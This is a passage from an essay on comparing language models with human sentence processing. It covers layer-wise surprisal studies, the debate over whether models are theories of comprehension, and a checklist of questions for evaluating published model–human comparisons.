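Here μ is the average of the ordinary lists at layer *L*, and Σ is their spread. In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, grammatical errors such as "The cats won't eating the food" stood out from layer 3 or 4. Most words that broke a verb's requirements, as when a plane *laughed* on the runway, stood out only from about layer 9. Merely implausible words, such as *sheriffs* in "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", stood out at no layer. Yet RoBERTa gave the plausible word, here *defendants*, a higher final probability in 94% of such pairs, so the layer scores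 did not capture a difference that the model's predictions reflected.

In RoBERTa, grammatical errors stand out earlier than odd meanings, which is a poor match for the brain. Early research linked odd meanings to the N400 and grammatical errors to the later P600. Li, Zhu and colleagues caution that later brain studies found exceptions to that division. They also found an exception in RoBERTa, where sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane" stood out as early as grammatical errors. In BERT and XLNet, a model of similar size, only grammatical errors stood out.

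Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, compared layers with the timing of human responses. In 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters, they turned each layer's output into word probabilities as if it were the last layer, then measured how much the resulting surprisal improved predictions of human data. The table's first two columns come from the same people reading the same texts. The other two come from a collection of stories, which people either read at their own pace or went through in the Maze task, choosing each next word from two options. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

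| Layers | First-pass time | N400 | Self-paced reading | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 34.8 | 0.06 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 35.4 | 0.10 | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Middle fifth | 32.0 | 0.15 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 23.1 | 0.20 | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 9.8 | 0.15 | 7.1 | 31.8 |

The faster responses fit earlier layers best, and the slower ones fit later layers best. At their best layers, larger models generally fitted human data as well as smaller ones or better. Choosing the best of up to 64 layers gives a large model more chances to fit well by luck. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because for the reading-time data, typically about 80% of a large model's internal layers beat the best final-layer result in its family.

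There are several reasons to be cautious about the layer study. In May 2025, the maintainers of the story collection reported that they had misaligned its self-paced reading times by one word. The layer study first appeared three months earlier, so its self-paced results may contain the error. The best layer also depends on the text. For one set of filler sentences, the last layers fitted even first-pass times best. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes another study in which early layers fitted ordinary reading and later layers fitted the difficulty of complex grammar. Most importantly, Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm the link between layers and timing for the P600 or for second-pass reading, the slow responses for which using layers as a substitute for time would be most useful.

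The layers may differ in how much context they use rather than in which moment of reading they represent. Surprisal from early layers closely resembles bigram surprisal, and later layers draw on more of the text. The vegetarian premise might therefore affect surprisal from a late layer but not from an early one, much as it affected total reading times but not first-pass times in the first cat experiment. Measuring surprisal at every layer for the cat passages would test this.

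Different models also reach similar predictions through different intermediate steps. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared the smallest GPT-2, a Pythia model of similar size and RoBERTa. GPT-2's and Pythia's final probabilities for sentence completions correlated at 0.92. But for a sentence about Easter Island, the top guesses in Pythia's second layer were strings of brackets, while GPT-2's first layer already favoured *the* and *a*. Some of this difference may come from the method, which converts early layers into word predictions using a step meant for the last layer. That step works particularly badly on Pythia's early layers because of how the model encodes words. Still, a claim that layer 2 corresponds to a reader's first 200 milliseconds needs to hold in more than one model.

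Ding's study adds a further complication by suggesting that a model revises its analysis across words as well as across layers. Ding replaced the stored numbers for *the deer* in the hunting sentence with those from a version whose comma keeps *the deer* from being the object of *hunted*. In models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, this removed almost all of the abandoned reading's influence on the next sentence. Replacing the numbers for *ran into the woods* made little difference. The numbers for the earlier words still reflected the abandoned reading, although those for the later words reflected the correct one.

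Plain corrections had a similar effect. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave *Thursday* more probability than they did when it was the day of a different event. The false premise in the cat sentences may likewise keep some influence after "In reality". But this lingering influence doesn't explain the wrong answers about the deer, because the sentences that most influenced later text were not the ones about which models most often answered yes.

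### Are language models theories of comprehension?

Levy saw it as an advantage that surprisal theory doesn't depend on how a system arrives at its probabilities. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a theory of comprehension should say what readers represent and what they do with it. In their view, a researcher who tries hundreds of models and keeps the best fit has learned little about readers. They cite the misaligned story data, which had supported many successful analyses, as a sign that a model can fit well despite a serious error in the data. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because difficulty in self-paced reading often spills over to the next word.

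They are right that surprisal theory needs an assumption about the reader. If reading time is *T* = α + β*S*, then any time corresponds to some probability:

$$P = 2^{-(T-\alpha)/\beta}$$

A researcher free to choose the probabilities in surprisal theory could fit almost any set of reading times. The theory makes a risky prediction only if it assumes that a model's probabilities approximate those in a reader's mind. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) calls this the "cognitivist assumption".

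Oh and Linzen want to give models humanlike memory and design new experiments to measure how closely models match people. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that changing a model's memory changes the algorithm, and that adjusting models until they match people is just more curve fitting. This objection holds if researchers tune the memory limit to the reading times they want to explain, but it is much weaker if they take the limit from separate memory experiments, because the prediction can then fail. One informative failure came from Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, who limited how many analyses a model keeps but did not get human-sized slowdowns.

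Resnik's *Are language models models?* (2026) raises a deeper objection, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. According to Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Resnik doubts that language models are useful as cognitive models at any of these levels, and above all doubts that their steps resemble ours. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like human ones. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both catch prey but find it in different ways, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes.

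Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, even if the shark's method turned out to be different. They also expect more convergence between models and humans than Resnik does, partly because a hard problem leaves few workable solutions. Resnik answers that language, unlike recognising objects by sight, consists of distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald think psycholinguists have exaggerated how separate these subproblems are.

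*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects the models more broadly, arguing that they are useless for linguistics because they analyse strings of words, whereas human language rests on an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still learn structure, just as children learn grammar from sound. The probing studies support this, but finding structure in a model doesn't show that readers use it the same way.

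The shark argument justifies running sentence experiments on the models, but not treating a match with human data as evidence of a shared mechanism. Wilcox and colleagues, who treat networks as experimental subjects, say that a network is no more a theory of language than a human brain is. Experiments on networks can still help explain human results. For the related anomaly effect, they suggested a simpler explanation that researchers can now test in people. Comparing mechanisms directly is harder because, as *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out, researchers don't yet understand the brain's processing stages well enough to agree on what a successful mapping would look like.

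### A checklist for published claims

Shah and colleagues offer guidelines for researchers who compare models with people. Several of the questions below adapt them for someone reading the results.

| Question | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Would word association, word frequency or a bigram model give the same result? | Crediting a model with understanding because *cabbages* goes with *vegetarians* |
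| Which human response did the researchers use, and when did they measure it? | Treating agreement with people's considered answers as agreement with their reading |
| Did people and models do the same task, down to the punctuation? | Mistaking the effect of a missing comma for a difference in processing |
| Did the researchers compare the size of the effects as well as their direction? | Calling a prediction successful when it covers a tenth of the human slowdown |
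| Did they choose the model, layer and scoring method before seeing the fit? | Mistaking the best of many attempts for a prediction |
| If the model failed, did a question or a probe also fail? | Concluding that the model lacks knowledge that its word probabilities don't reflect |
| Does the result hold across models, items and readers? | Generalising from one model, a few sentences or an average that describes nobody |
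| Did anyone change the model's training or internal activity and get the predicted result? | Inferring a shared process from similar output |
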